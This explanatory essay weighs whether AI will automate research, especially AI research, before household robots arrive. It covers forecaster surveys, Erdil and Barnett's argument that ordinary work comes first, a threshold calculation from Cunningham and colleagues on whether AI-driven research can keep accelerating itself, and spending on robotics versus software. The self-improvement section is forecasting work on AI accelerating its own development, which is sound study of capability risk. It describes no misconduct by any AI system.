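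Forecasters disagree about how much faster AI progress would affect the physical world. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would run at three times its earlier pace for some two-year period before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. If AI first outperformed people on open-ended, month-long research projects, those estimates rose to 20.5% and 18%. The groups nearly agreed on the chance of acceleration in that case, but still disagreed about its consequences. Even assuming the threefold acceleration, superforecasters doubted that it would produce effects such as a doubling of world energy use within a year, partly because of physical barriers. The survey was small and didn't ask about household robots.

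### The case for ordinary work first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reject the assumption that machines will automate science and then everything else. Their argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) is roughly this:

1. Automating a researcher's whole job requires managing long projects, coordinating with people, operating software and handling equipment, as well as reasoning.
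2. Many ordinary jobs need only some of these skills, or less of them.
3. AI will therefore automate much ordinary work before it fully automates research.

For evidence, they reviewed the 14 tasks that the O\*NET database lists for medical scientists and judged that only six, such as writing articles and grant applications, needed nothing beyond abstract reasoning. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The most important task is following safety procedures when handling toxic materials. They then had a language model sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and much of that work also involved physical handling or complex use of a computer.

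These are judgements rather than test results, and some are out of date. Erdil and Barnett say that planning and directing studies takes more than abstract reasoning. That is fair, but the work doesn't require physical skills, and agents have since become much better at long projects. The argument also concerns only full research automation, so even if it is right, AI could do research under human direction, or even prove an Erdős conjecture, long before it can run a shop.

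"Ordinary work" also doesn't have to include housework. The examples given are retail workers, estate agents and IT professionals, and AI could take over much IT work without being able to do any housework. The argument puts household robots before full research automation only if it concerns research with a physical component. It is persuasive for work like the mouse surgery described earlier, which needs dexterous hands.

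AI research needs very little physical work, so AI could take over AI researchers' jobs without robots. Someone would still have to make the chips and build the data centres, but AI researchers don't do that work. Mathematics could also be automated without robots. It is unclear whether automating AI research would produce enough progress to automate the other sciences or housework.

### Can AI research keep accelerating itself?

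Erdil and Barnett doubt that software alone could sustain an acceleration in AI research, because the research also needs computing power for experiments. They argue that if researchers' effort and experiments complement each other as strongly as labour and machinery do in American manufacturing, the acceleration would end before making AI ten times more efficient.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. By this they mean that progress would keep speeding up with no growth in human staff or computing power. In their basic calculation it does so if three numbers multiply to more than one:

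return to research × research effort gained per point of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

For the first number, they note that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of about 1. The last number is about 6.5, meaning that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The middle number therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

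Nobody has measured this directly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues spread the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. That comes to about 9% a point, which is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is too high. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

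An average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If all of the fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. In METR (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR later estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled, but a faster rate won't necessarily keep rising without more chips.

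Even a sustained acceleration might not bring household robots sooner. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, with rapid progress in mathematics and software and slow progress in messier work. Housework is among the messiest kinds of work. Narrow research might still help robots if it produced, say, a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which robots need.

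### Money and attention

AI companies have put far more into software than into robots. OpenAI reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter, about three times the $3.5 billion of computing that Figure has committed to training its robot models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that $85 billion worth of American data-centre projects had been cancelled over three years. Those cancelled projects alone were worth 24 times Figure's commitment. These comparisons are rough because no single pair of totals compares the two fields fairly. OpenAI's loss includes the cost of serving customers, and data centres can train robots too.

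OpenAI's decisions also show that it favoured coding models over robotics. It wound down its robotics team in 2020, rebuilt one in 2024 and dissolved it as a separate unit in November 2026, moving the staff into its research and applied divisions. Altman had reportedly told the company to drop "side quests". OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. It denies retreating from robotics, and unwire.hk reports that it is developing a humanoid that Altman hopes to show in 2027.

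Research may be ahead partly because companies chose to work on it. In July Anthropic tested general language models on LIBERO, a set of robot-arm tasks, and the best one succeeded 5.5% of the time, while a model built for robots scored 86%, according to Understanding Robots. Specialised effort clearly helps. Robot models are also small. The largest in wide use have at most about 15 billion adjustable values, compared with an estimated trillions in a model like Astra. But they are small partly for technical reasons, because a robot has to react quickly and may lose its internet connection.

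These priorities partly reflect difficulty. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI gave up its first robotics team because robot data was so expensive. Companies can also sell a coding agent as soon as it is useful and use it to build the next one, whereas a robot that folds half the laundry brings in little money and can't yet improve its own design. More investment would probably bring household robots sooner, but robot hands would still cost more to make than software costs to copy, and companies still couldn't test ten years of wear by renting more computers.
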